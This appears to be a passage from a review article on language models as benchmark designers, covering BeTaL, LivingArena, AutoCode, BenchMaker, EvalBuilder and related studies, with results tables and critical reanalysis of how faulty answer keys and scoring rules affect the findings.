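| Random search with feedback | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5, prompt alone | 28.3 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5, BeTaL | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
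| Claude Opus 4.1, prompt alone | 11.7 | 26.1 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, BeTaL | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4, prompt alone | 20.8 | 39.1 | 31.9 |
| Grok 4, BeTaL | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

Without feedback, the designers were poor at predicting the effects of their settings. On the board task, all three did worse than random settings. With feedback, they came much closer to the target, except that Claude Opus 4.1 did no better on arithmetic than it had with a prompt alone.

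Much of the improvement comes from the feedback itself. The search in the second row uses no language model, only random settings and variations on the ones that worked, but it also receives o4-mini's scores as feedback. BeTaL's errors are only 1.1 to 2.8 times smaller than this search's, less than the two- to fourfold improvement that Dsouza and colleagues report over their baselines. The designers' reasoning helped most on the airline task.

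The differences between designers are too uncertain to support a ranking. Dsouza and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and many of the confidence intervals are wider than the errors (5.3 ± 12.8 points for GPT-5 on the board task). This is partly because the batches were small. Each round of the airline task used 30 questions, so luck partly determined which of the ten rounds did best. GPT-5's error on that task rose from 5.3 points during the search to 13.2 on the final questions.

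The results also depend on which model answers the questions. Dsouza and colleagues gave the questions tuned for o4-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores were similar on the airline task but further from the targets on the other two. Even so, questions tuned to be harder for o4-mini were generally harder for the other models too.

BeTaL controls the average score, which is looser than controlling the difficulty of each question. A benchmark on which o4-mini scores 50% might consist of questions that it passes half the time, or of equal numbers of trivial and impossible questions. Both would meet a 50% target exactly, but the trivial and impossible questions would be little help in telling whether one model is slightly better than another.

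A person still has to decide which settings the program should have, which limits what the designer can do. Dsouza and colleagues tried handing over that job too, by asking Claude Opus 4.1 to propose a full list of settings for the airline task. They then programmed the feasible ones by hand. The model added several settings about the customer, including how cooperative the customer is, whether the customer states preferences or only implies them, and whether the customer gives details all at once or gradually.

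With these settings BeTaL could still hit the harder targets, with errors as low as 1.1 points for the 50% target and 1.7 for the 25% target. On the easier targets, its errors reached 24.4 points for GPT-5 and 23.3 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 15.6 and 13.3 on the human-designed settings. The new settings apparently gave the designers many ways to make a booking harder and too few to make it easy. This was one list from one model, so it is weak evidence about what models can do in general. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) applies a similar loop to training. A model adjusts the settings of the program that generates its own practice tasks, targeting specific kinds of failure instead of just raising the difficulty.

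## Anticipating where other models fail

A designer who aims a question at a specific weakness predicts which models will fail it and why. Suppose a designer sees a model answer "March 9" to the calendar question about 1900 and infers that it treats every fourth year as a leap year. The designer can test this by asking for the date 90 days after December 10, 2099, where the model should be a day early again, and 90 days after December 10, 1999, where it should be right. A designer can also write a hard question without knowing anything about the models. For example, most models would fail to multiply two 40-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

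*ProbeLLM* (2026) similarly distinguishes a failure case, a single item a model gets wrong, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. A designer can collect failure cases just by asking enough hard questions, but needs some idea of what is going wrong to find a failure mode.

A question aimed at one model's weakness may still be a poor benchmark item. *ArenaBencher* warns that such a question can be trivial for other models, and that a benchmark full of them gives unstable rankings.

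### The rules of LivingArena

LivingArena, which Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, tests whether models can find each other's weaknesses. Ten models were matched in 45 pairs, and each pair played four games. Each game had 20 rounds, with each model acting as designer in ten and answerer in the other ten, for a total of 3,600 rounds.

Before each round, the designer receives a record of the match so far, including its earlier questions, the opponent's full answers and the verdicts on them. It then submits a new question, an answer key and a checking procedure that others can repeat. Three models from outside the tournament (Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.2) act as judges, and the opponent sees the question only if all three accept it. They also grade the answer by majority vote. Answerers are told to sound confident even when guessing, so the designer has to learn from wrong answers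 and can't rely on signs of doubt.

| Outcome of the round | Designer's points | Answerer's points |
|---|---|---|
| A judge rejects the question | −1 | 0 |
| The opponent answers correctly | 0 | 1 |
| The opponent fails (a "hit") | 1, or less for repeats | 0 |

Repeated hits in a subject earn less credit during the first eight rounds. The first two hits earn full credit, the third earns 0.5 and any further ones earn 0.2. In the last two rounds every hit earns full credit, so that a designer can use its best attack again.

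A designer's net score is its average number of points per round.

| Designer | Hits | Rejected | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.1% | 9.7% | 0.132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 8.1% | 0.119 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.2% | 10.6% | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.8% | 10.8% | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.3% | 13.1% | −0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.6% | 17.8% | −0.092 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.7% | 22.2% | −0.157 |
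| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 20.8% | −0.175 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1% | 20.8% | −0.178 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4% | 30.0% | −0.256 |

Each model wrote 360 questions. GPT-5.5 had 83 hits and 35 rejections. Its published net score of 0.132 equals (82.5 − 35)/360, which implies that one hit earned only half a point. Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 hits and 108 rejections, for a net score of (16 − 108)/360 = −0.256.

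Opponents correctly answered about two thirds of the questions designed by GPT-5.5 (67%) and Opus 4.6 (66%). Most of GPT-5.5's remaining questions were valid ones that the opponent failed, while most of Opus 4.6's never reached the opponent because of flaws such as a calculation that contradicted the answer key. Opponents failed only 6% of Opus 4.6's accepted questions, compared with 26% of GPT-5.5's.

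Models that rank higher as designers also tend to rank higher as answerers (a correlation of 0.758), but Opus 4.6, which answered 91.3% of the accepted questions correctly, is a clear exception.

### Safe questions would have scored higher

Seven of the ten designers have a negative net score. Any of them could have scored about zero by asking for 7 × 8 in every round, since the judges would accept the question and the opponent would answer it correctly. A designer that did only this would have come fourth, ahead of both DeepSeek models, without learning anything about the other models.

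The score therefore rewards a designer for asking an ambitious question only when a hit is more likely than a rejection. For Opus 4.6, a rejection was nearly seven times as likely as a hit. The score is useful for judging a model that will write tests without supervision. But a low net score may come from ambition as well as from a lack of skill, and an ambitious designer is more useful than a cautious one if someone can easily discard its bad questions.

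The match rules also encourage designers to ask risky questions. A model wins a game by scoring more points than its opponent over both roles. The designer loses a point if its question is rejected, and the opponent gains one if the question is easy, so either outcome leaves the designer one point further behind. For a model that is playing to win, a rejected question is therefore no worse than an easy one. The designers' instructions mostly stress their own gains and losses, but the designers also receive the running score. Because of this incentive, the hit and rejection rates are more informative than the net score.

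### Following up on a failure

Chen and colleagues checked whether designers used the record of the match. Designers stayed in the same subject for the next question 20.2% of the time after a hit, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer.

The designers clearly responded to the results, mostly by moving on from subjects where the opponent had done well and perhaps not by targeting its weaknesses. A designer that picked one of the six subjects at random each time would return to the same subject in 16.7% of cases. The designers returned only slightly more often than that after a hit, and far less often after a correct answer.

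The instructions explain part of this, because they tell designers to look for weaknesses in new subjects. In a control run, Chen and colleagues removed the running score, the language about attacking weaknesses and the demand for ever harder questions. Designers then returned to a subject after 35.6% of hits, up from 24.7% in a matching run with the full instructions, and after 11.4% of correct answers, up from 3.5%. The hit rate hardly changed, at 8.0% compared with 7.4%.

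In the regular rounds of the main tournament, only 125 of 2,880 questions were real follow-ups, meaning that they returned to a subject in which the same designer had already scored a hit against the same opponent. Opponents failed 37 of them, or 30%, three times the overall hit rate. GPT-5.5 had the best record, with 14 hits from 25 follow-ups, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 37% to 73%. Most of the other designers wrote too few follow-ups to compare.

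### Whether the weaknesses are real

A hit might come from an odd question without reflecting a general weakness in the opponent. To check, Chen and colleagues used the first two of the four games between each pair to find subjects in which an answerer had failed, then looked at its answers to new questions in the last two.

| Author of the new questions | Failure rate where the answerer had failed before | Failure rate elsewhere |
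|---|---|---|
| The same designer | 31.4% | 7.1% |
| A different designer | 18.3% | 3.6% |

The second row is more important because a failure that depended on one designer's peculiar style or faulty answer keys would be unlikely to recur with another designer's questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that LivingArena often finds lasting weaknesses. They also report a correlation of 0.81 between the answerers' error rates by subject in the two halves.

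But these comparisons don't separate weakness in one subject from general weakness. GPT-5.2, run with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, run with minimum reasoning, each failed about a third of the questions they received. By a rough count, they account for more than half of all the hits in the tournament. A model that has already failed in a subject is therefore likely to be one of these two, and they will keep failing in every subject.

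A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that no model has a special weakness and that each fails at its own overall rate in all six subjects. In the first two games, an answerer receives about three accepted questions per subject from each designer. With the published accuracies, the expected failure rates are about 22% in subjects where the model had failed before and 8% elsewhere. For the comparison across designers, if a subject counts as one where the model had failed before once any designer has found a failure in it, the expected rates are about 15% and 3%.

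Differences in overall strength could therefore produce most of both gaps. The observed rates after an earlier failure are somewhat higher than the calculation predicts. This could reflect specific weaknesses, but some subjects are also harder for everyone. A better test would compare each answerer's failure rate in the exposed subject with its own rate in the others, adjusting for each subject's difficulty. Until someone runs that test, the results are good evidence that hits are not just accidents, but weaker evidence that designers discover specific weaknesses.

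### Subjects and judges

The six tournaments restricted to a single subject had 900 rounds each.

| Subject | Hits | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 12.4% | 23.3% |
| Logic | 9.2% | 39.6% |
| Code and algorithms | 9.0% | 24.4% |
| Language | 7.2% | 30.0% |
| Natural science | 4.8% | 18.1% |
| Humanities and social science | 1.4% | 14.4% |

Rejections outnumbered hits in every subject. Logic questions are hard to answer, and writing ones the judges accept is even harder. In the humanities, designers found only about 13 failures in 900 rounds, so a few points can decide the ranking. GPT-5.2 came first there and ninth or tenth in each of the other subjects.

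The overall ranking was steadier. It correlated at 0.964 with the ranking from the run with reduced instructions, and the top five models were the same in both. But these rankings, too, combine designing with answering.

All of these results depend on the three judges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no experts have systematically audited the judges' decisions, and that the judges may make the same mistakes. The judges must reject a question when in doubt, and one vote is enough to reject it. If each judge independently rejected 10% of sound questions, designers would lose 27% of their sound questions, and probably a larger share of the hardest ones. The judges could also all accept a wrong answer key, in which case an opponent that answers correctly gives the designer a false hit. About 3,010 questions passed the judges, and about 358 of them were hits. If 3% of the accepted questions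 had wrong keys and the opponents answered them correctly, about a quarter of the hits would be false.

The rejection rate also varied between runs. It averaged 16.4% in the main tournament and 24.4% in the full-instruction run used as a comparison for reduced instructions, so the exact rate in any one run shouldn't carry much weight.

### Adversarial questions without feedback

In BenchBench, the models designing benchmarks had to anticipate failures without seeing any answers. Zheng and colleagues' quotas included adversarial questions, which they intended to target the ways models fail. They treated this as separate from depth of reasoning, since a question can be tricky without requiring much reasoning. But the instructions asked only for harder or "edge-case" questions and did not mention language models' weaknesses, so a designer could follow them by writing questions that are tricky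 for people but not for models.

Zheng and colleagues measured success by how far the strong answerers' accuracy fell from each designer's standard questions to its adversarial ones. The drop varied widely between designers and subjects. Their example of effective adversarial design is Qwen3-Next's theory-of-mind questions in Chinese, where accuracy fell by 62.1 percentage points.

A fall that large means the strong models passed at most 38% of the adversarial questions, when guessing among four options would give 25%. The questions may have exposed a serious weakness. They may also have had wrong answer keys, or described social situations that reasonable readers interpret differently. Qwen3-Next had the highest share of broken items among the six main designers, which is a reason to check the answer keys first.

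Even a modest share of wrong answer keys can make a designer seem good at anticipating where models fail. Suppose strong models pass 90% of a designer's standard questions, and its adversarial questions are no harder except that 20% have wrong keys. If the filter misses those questions and the verifier marks correct answers to them wrong, measured accuracy on the adversarial set falls to 72%, and the designer appears to have found an 18-point weakness that doesn't exist.

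Zheng and colleagues therefore count a fall as informative only if the questions pass the filter and still distinguish between models. The filter removed 18.5% of the adversarial questions and 8.1% of the standard ones. Asking for trickier questions seems to produce more faulty ones, although some of the rejected questions may have been sound.

### Questions that people built from observed errors

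Humanity's First Exam relied on people to anticipate where models would fail. Kelly and colleagues started from AI mistakes that users had posted on social media, wrote new questions about the same skills, and kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question, changing names or layouts but not the task. After a test with human volunteers, 251 groups of questions remained, and an audit removed 115 of them for problems such as ambiguity or wrong answers. People, like models, evidently find it hard to write sound questions that models fail.

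Of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting questions, and all 16 failed some of the surviving questions. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon was consistently right on all four versions of a question in 80.5% of groups, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four had been unrelated. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely failed the other three.

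## Writing questions that have one correct answer

A model's failure on a question is informative only if the question is sound. A wrong answer key can penalize models that answer correctly and reward those that make the same mistake as the designer. Adding more questions reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for wrong keys. If 6% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly will score about 94% however long the test is.

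### How questions go wrong

Chen and colleagues read questions that LivingArena's judges had rejected. Often the designer could solve its own question, but the question, the working and the answer were inconsistent with each other. The first three rows of the table show faults they found, and the other rows show faults that are common elsewhere. Most of the examples are invented.

| Fault | Example |
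|---|---|
| The working contradicts the key | The designer's calculation ends in 42, but the key is 24. |
| The answer depends on an unstated software version | "What is 7/2 in Python?" Python 2 gives 3 and Python 3 gives 3.5. |
| The designer fixes the working but not the question | The question asks in how many orders five people can sit in a row (120). While checking, the designer switches to a round table and enters 24. |
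| Several answers are correct | "Name a prime number between 24 and 40." The key accepts only 29, but 31 and 37 are also prime. |
| No answer exists | The task is to draw two perpendicular lines, each at least 6 units long, inside a 4 × 4 square. The longest line that fits is about 5.7 units. |
| The scoring rejects correct answers | A hidden test uses an input that the problem rules out, and a correct program crashes. |

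In one LivingArena round, Claude Opus 4.7 changed a condition while checking its question, then submitted the question with the old condition. The output format may encourage this mistake, because designers have to write the question first, then the working, then the answer. A model that finds a flaw while writing the working has already written the question.

LivingArena's rejection rates cover more than wrong answer keys. The judges had to reject a question if its working contained a flaw, even if the key was right. A designer that repeatedly failed to produce readable output also received a rejection.

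### Why programming contests are a strict test

AutoCode, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has language models write problems for programming contests. A contestant submits a program, which must pass every hidden test within limits on time and memory. The problem setter writes these tests without seeing any of the submitted programs, yet the tests must reliably accept correct programs and reject wrong ones.

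The permitted size of the input also affects what a problem tests. Suppose a problem can be solved slowly by comparing every pair of numbers in a list or quickly by sorting the list. With 200,000 numbers, there are about 20 billion pairs, too many to compare within a two-second limit, so only the sorting program passes. With 1,000 numbers, there are only about 500,000 pairs, so both programs pass and the problem no longer tests whether the contestant found the better method.

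AutoCode builds the tests for a problem from three main parts:

- **The validator** is a program that rejects inputs that break the problem's rules. A language model writes 40 trial inputs, of which 10 are legal and 30 just barely illegal, along with three candidate validators. AutoCode keeps the candidate that classifies the most inputs correctly. For the problem about perpendicular lines, a minimum length of 5 in a 4 × 4 square is legal, and a minimum of 6 is not.
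- **The generator** produces the test inputs. It covers small cases exhaustively, adds random and extreme ones, and builds inputs that make slow programs run out of time. The validator then removes any illegal inputs.
- **The checker** decides whether a program's output is correct. Comparing it with a stored answer is often not enough, because a problem may accept any valid path through a maze, for example. AutoCode again chooses among three candidates using 40 trial cases.

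In some problems, the solution must exchange messages with a judging program, for example to guess a hidden number from replies of "higher" or "lower". For these, the model creates faulty versions of a correct solution by making small changes to it. AutoCode then picks the judging program that accepts the correct solution and rejects the largest number of faulty versions.

The same model writes the candidate validators and the trial cases for choosing between them. If it gets a rule wrong, it may make the same mistake in both, and a faulty validator will appear correct.

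### Agreement with official verdicts

Zhou and colleagues tested AutoCode on 7,538 existing problems, with 26 human submissions for each. Half of the submissions were correct according to the official verdict. The table compares AutoCode, using OpenAI's o3, with two earlier collections of test data.

| Test data | Agreement with official verdicts | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
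|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

All three reject correct programs more often than they accept wrong ones. CodeContests rejects nearly half of the correct programs, and even AutoCode rejects about one in seven. Zhou and colleagues attribute many such rejections to illegal test inputs, so they put much effort into the validator.

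AutoCode agreed with 98.7% of the official verdicts on 720 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces. The paper's abstract compares this with 81% for HardTests, but Zhou and colleagues could not run the earlier methods on the recent problems. For those problems, they also used a stronger model, GPT-5, and submissions written by language models instead of people. The fair comparison is 91.1% for AutoCode against 81.0% for HardTests, which is still a large improvement.

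The average can also be high even when many problems have wrong verdicts. Each of the 720 problems had 33 submissions, and AutoCode judged all 33 correctly for 85.6% of the problems. About one problem in seven had at least one wrong verdict, although few had more than three.

### Writing new problems

To create a new problem, AutoCode gives the model a random Codeforces problem of easy or medium difficulty and asks it to add, remove or change conditions. This imitates human problem setters, since all eight whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed said they often start from an existing problem.

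The model also writes two solutions, an efficient one and a brute-force one that tries every possibility. The brute-force program is slow but simple, so it is less likely to contain a mistake. AutoCode accepts the problem only if both programs give the same answer on every test that the brute-force one can finish.

This check removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct efficient solution from 86% to 94%. If both percentages describe the same set of problems, the check removed more problems with correct solutions (about 17 of every 100) than with wrong ones (about 10). The number with correct solutions fell from 86 to about 69, and the number with wrong ones fell from 14 to about 4. The check may have removed problems with correct solutions because the brute-force program or the tests were faulty.

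The check also discards valid problems that the model cannot solve itself. These made up about 4.2% of the problems the model wrote, and they may be among the most useful for testing strong models.

Leading competitive programmers then rated the problems on a scale that reflected correctness, quality and novelty. They considered 61.6% good enough for training language models and 3.2% for the top international student contests. (Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure as over 80% after filtering.) They found that the model mostly combined familiar algorithms and rarely produced a new idea.

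Some mistakes remained after all of this. The paper prints two of the new problems in full, and both include a worked sample with the wrong answer. In one, two restaurant chains want to open as many restaurants as possible in a town. Neighboring junctions cannot have different chains, and junctions two steps apart cannot have the same chain. For five junctions in a row, the sample gives a maximum of three restaurants. But one chain can take junctions 1 and 2 and the other can take 4 and 5, for a total of four.

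The paper presents the other problem as an example of contest-level quality. The task is to find the fewest row and column flips that turn part of a grid of zeros and ones into a certain pattern. One sample gives the answer 5, but no combination of flips produces the pattern anywhere in that grid, so the answer should be −1, which the published solution program would also print. The hidden tests may still be right, but a contestant who trusts the sample could abandon a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models struggle to write flawless samples.

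### BenchMaker

In most subjects, a designer can't check its answer keys by running two programs. BenchMaker, the benchmark-writing system from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, has the model check its own work instead. The model reviews each step as it writes a question and starts again if it finds an error. It then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the reasoning behind the two and chooses one.

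The paper evaluates the resulting benchmarks on ten criteria:

- **Validity:** whether the keys are correct, and whether the items test the requested subject.
- **Diversity:** how varied the items are in vocabulary, in meaning, and in which models pass them.
- **Difficulty:** how well the difficulty labels match models' actual error rates, and how hard the hardest items are.
- **The benchmark as a whole:** whether models' scores agree with those on a human-written benchmark, whether rewording the request changes the scores, and what each item costs in time and money.

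The table compares benchmarks that BenchMaker generated using GPT-4o mini with three human-written benchmarks. Agreement is the Pearson correlation between 21 models' scores on a generated benchmark and their scores on its human-written counterpart. o3-mini rated how correct the answer keys were, on a scale where the human-written benchmark scores 1.

| Human-written benchmark | Agreement in scores | Correctness of keys, simple prompt | Correctness of keys, BenchMaker |
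|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.931 | 0.692 | 0.922 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and language) | 0.969 | 0.882 | 1.032 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.946 | 0.878 | 0.987 |

The scores agree closely, but the 21 models range from old 7-billion-parameter systems to DeepSeek-V3, and almost any reasonable test would put models that different in roughly the right order. BenchMaker's answer keys are slightly less accurate than the human ones in mathematics and common sense. The 1.032 for MMLU-Pro means the judge rated BenchMaker's keys higher than the human ones, not that they were all correct. In the hand check of 80 items, 7.5% were faulty, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 15%.

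After BenchMaker's two checks to correct the mathematics answer keys, models failed 43.4% of the hardest questions, down from 54.8%. The paper suggests that wrong keys had made the models look worse than they were. BenchMaker's model may also have thrown out hard questions because it couldn't confirm the answers. Agreement with MATH rose from 0.78 to 0.85 over the same steps. It reached 0.93 when BenchMaker deliberately made the questions harder and more varied, even though the keys became a little less accurate.

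### How far to trust a result when some keys are wrong

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* also derives a formula for deciding whether one model is really better than another on a benchmark with some bad keys. Let K be the share of items with random keys, and p the chance that a model's answer matches one of them. If θ is a model's true accuracy on the sound items, its expected score is

π = (1 − K)θ + Kp

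For two models A and B, the term Kp cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

π_A − π_B = (1 − K)(θ_A − θ_B)

Bad keys therefore shrink the gap but do not reverse it. To test whether the gap could be due to luck, the formula divides it by its standard error, as in the test for saturation, using only the observed scores and the number of items N:

z = (π_A − π_B) / SE, where SE = √( π_A(1 − π_A)/N + π_B(1 − π_B)/N )

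A z above 1.64 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if A were no better than B.

Suppose model A's true accuracy is 80%, model B's is 74%, and the benchmark has 500 items. With perfect keys, z is 0.06/0.0265, or 2.26. Now suppose 10% of the keys are wrong, and each model matches a wrong key 10% of the time. A's expected score is 0.9 × 80% + 1% = 73%, and B's is 67.6%. The gap shrinks to 5.4 points, and z falls to 0.054/0.0288, or 1.87. The result is still significant, but less convincing.

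Bad keys tend to make a ranking less significant, because a larger K tends to make z smaller. In this example, the benchmark would need about 730 items to provide as much evidence as 500 items with perfect keys. The paper's conclusion that bad keys don't affect significance is misleading. It relies on K not appearing in the formula for z, but that only means z can be calculated without knowing K.

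A more serious problem is that the formula assumes both models match wrong keys equally often. When a model writes the benchmark, the wrong keys are its own mistakes, and a related model may make the same ones. If B matches 70% of the wrong keys and A only 10%, B's expected score rises to 73.6%, and B scores higher than A despite being the weaker model. If the true gap were only two points, B would overtake A if its match rate on the wrong keys were more than 18 percentage points higher. The formula is therefore most reliable when neither model is related to the designer.

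### Exam questions in game theory

In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) tested whether people can tell a professor's exam questions from a model's. They collected undergraduate game-theory problems from instructors at five American universities and had GPT-5 write others, using either a short prompt or a long one that told it to make its problems pass as human. The final collection had 90 problems from the instructors and 90 from each prompt. Gemini 3.0 Pro rewrote all the problems in the same style and wrote all the solutions, so that the judges could not rely on tone or formatting.

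The judges were 35 economics doctoral students and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory, all at Northwestern University. Each classified 40 problems as human- or AI-written and earned 50 cents for every correct guess. About two thirds of them could see the solutions.

The judges were right 50.9% of the time on average, and their individual results looked like guessing. They mistook 55% of GPT-5's problems for human ones. But as a group, they had picked up a faint difference. When Golub and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the true labels at random, only 1.4% of the shuffled versions matched the judges' 2,680 guesses as well as the real labels did. The difference was clearest among judges who saw the solutions and felt at least fairly confident. They were right 53.4% of the time.

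A simple statistical model did better, with 67% to 70% accuracy. Its most consistent predictor was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Solutions to the professors' problems were on average 2.27 times as long as the problems, compared with 1.96 times for the problems GPT-5 wrote from the short prompt and 1.66 times for those it wrote from the long one. The professors' problems seem to require more reasoning per word of setup. Telling GPT-5 to imitate a human apparently made its problems less like the professors'.

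Golub and colleagues stress that they measured whether judges could tell the problems apart, not whether the problems were good. The study is weak evidence that GPT-5 avoids glaring faults, since judges would have recognized an obviously broken problem as GPT-5's. But they spent a median of 30 seconds on each problem, too little time to check a solution. Gemini also had to keep each original solution valid when it rewrote a problem, and may have cleared up ambiguities.

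### What experts can see

When every model on a panel fails a problem, experts who work through it can tell whether it is very hard or has the wrong answer key. When some models pass, experts can check whether those models share the designer's mistake. They can also recognize an old contest problem with a new story, which mostly tests memory even if it separates strong models from weak ones. Zhou and colleagues' raters also gave lower marks to problems that relied on obscure knowledge, though these might separate models just as well as elegant problems do.

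Models are not yet a good substitute for this kind of review. o3's ratings of the problems correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings (0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty). The experts agreed with one another fairly well on quality (0.71), but so did o3 and GPT-4o (0.72), so two models can apparently share a standard of quality that is almost unrelated to the experts'.

Experts overlook things too, as the faulty samples show. Running a correct program on the samples would have exposed both errors.

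### What filtering hides

Removing faulty questions improves a benchmark, but it also removes evidence about the designer. Suppose 5% of one designer's questions were faulty and 30% of another's. After a perfect filter, neither benchmark would contain any faulty questions, so readers couldn't tell which designer was more reliable. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing each designer's share of faulty questions, which ranged from 3.5% to 14.1%, alongside its discrimination.

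The share of rejected questions is only a rough guide to the error rate, because filters reject some good questions and keep some bad ones. By the rough calculation above, AutoCode's check removes about 70% of problems with wrong solutions and 20% of problems with correct solutions. The table applies those rates to the two designers, assuming each writes 100 questions.

| | 5 faulty questions | 30 faulty questions |
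|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the filter | 22.5 | 35 |
| Faulty questions that remain | 1.5 | 9 |
| Share of the finished benchmark that is faulty | 1.9% | 13.8% |

One designer makes six times as many errors as the other, but its rejection rate is only about one and a half times as high. To estimate the real error rate, someone has to check a sample of the rejected questions as well as the accepted ones:

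error rate = share kept × error rate among kept + share rejected × error rate among rejected

AutoCode's share of wrong solutions before filtering is 0.73 × 6% + 0.27 × 36%, or about 14%. BenchMaker's 7.5% covers only finished items, and the model may have abandoned many faulty drafts. A comparison of designers should include those drafts, though a team that just wants a benchmark can ignore them.

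## Building a cheap benchmark that agrees with an expensive one

Running one SWE-bench Verified task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $1.19, according to *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), or about $600 for all 500 tasks. Benchmarks with longer tasks can cost tens of thousands of dollars per run. A developer comparing dozens of versions of a model would therefore like a much cheaper test that ranks them in the same order.

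*EvalBuilder*, from October 2026, tests whether models can build a cheap benchmark that agrees with an expensive one. It comes closer to real benchmark engineering than any other study of models as benchmark designers. The model being tested writes the tasks and a program to grade them, tries both on other models, and revises them for hours.

### The assignment

The reference benchmark is either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The researchers have scores on it for ten models and show the designer the scores for seven: two Gemini models, two GLM models, and one each from DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax. They hold out Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

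The designer has up to 16 hours to produce about 50 tasks and a verifier:

1. It receives the seven visible models' reference scores, along with records of what each model did on the original tasks and whether it succeeded.
2. It writes new tasks, which must not copy the originals, and a verifier that grades the answers. The verifier may run code, look for certain text or consult a judge.
3. It sends the tasks to the visible models and grades their answers. A program supplied by the researchers then compares the results with the reference scores.
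4. It revises the tasks or the verifier and repeats the comparison, or goes back to an earlier version.
5. It submits one version, or a combination of several.

After submission, the researchers' system sends the tasks to all ten models again and grades the new answers with the submitted verifier. Only these new answers count towards the result, so a designer gains nothing by inventing answers or keeping only the convenient ones.

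### Order, level and range

The main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the new benchmark ranks in the same order as the reference scores. Only pairs with different reference scores are included, and a tie on the new benchmark counts as wrong. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 0.5 corresponds to a τ of zero.

Two other measures compare the scores themselves. Bias is the average amount by which the new scores exceed the reference scores. Spread is the standard deviation of the new scores divided by that of the reference scores, so a value below 1 means that the models' scores are closer together on the new benchmark. The invented scores below show how a benchmark can do well on each measure while doing poorly on another.

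| Model | Reference | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 30 | 47 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 40 | 46 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 50 | 44 |
| D | 30 | 60 | 60 | 43 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bias | | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread | | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

Benchmark X is fine for choosing a model, but it scores every model far too high. Benchmark Y's scores have the right level and range, but it ranks the models in reverse order. Benchmark Z ranks the models correctly, but their scores are so close that a few lucky answers could reverse the order.

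### What five designers achieved

Five models each built one benchmark per reference. Bias is in percentage points.

| Designer | Reference | Accuracy, all pairs | Visible models only | Pairs with a held-out model | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.750 | −20.7 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Terminal-Bench | 0.622 | 0.667 | 0.583 | +13.4 | 0.88 |
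| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench | 0.489 | 0.381 | 0.583 | +27.7 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.417 | +15.8 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench | 0.444 | 0.571 | 0.333 | +33.6 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.682 | +7.9 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.682 | +22.2 | 0.27 |
| GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench | 0.571 | 0.550 | 0.591 | −6.0 | 0.98 |
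| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench | 0.429 | 0.550 | 0.318 | +1.8 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.136 | −17.3 | 3.91 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's benchmark came closest to the SWE-bench scores, missing them by only 3 points on average, yet it put most pairs of models in the wrong order. This can happen because the reference scores are close together, so a benchmark that gives every model roughly the average score will have a small error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's benchmark exaggerated the differences between models to nearly four times their real size and got their direction wrong more often than right. The scores from GLM-5.2's SWE-bench proxy had almost the same spread as the reference scores, but the proxy ordered only 24 of 42 pairs correctly.

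Half of the ten benchmarks did worse than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin for each pair. Together, the ten benchmarks ordered 232 of 435 pairs correctly, or 53%. For pairs with a held-out model, they ordered 117 of 230 correctly, or 51%.

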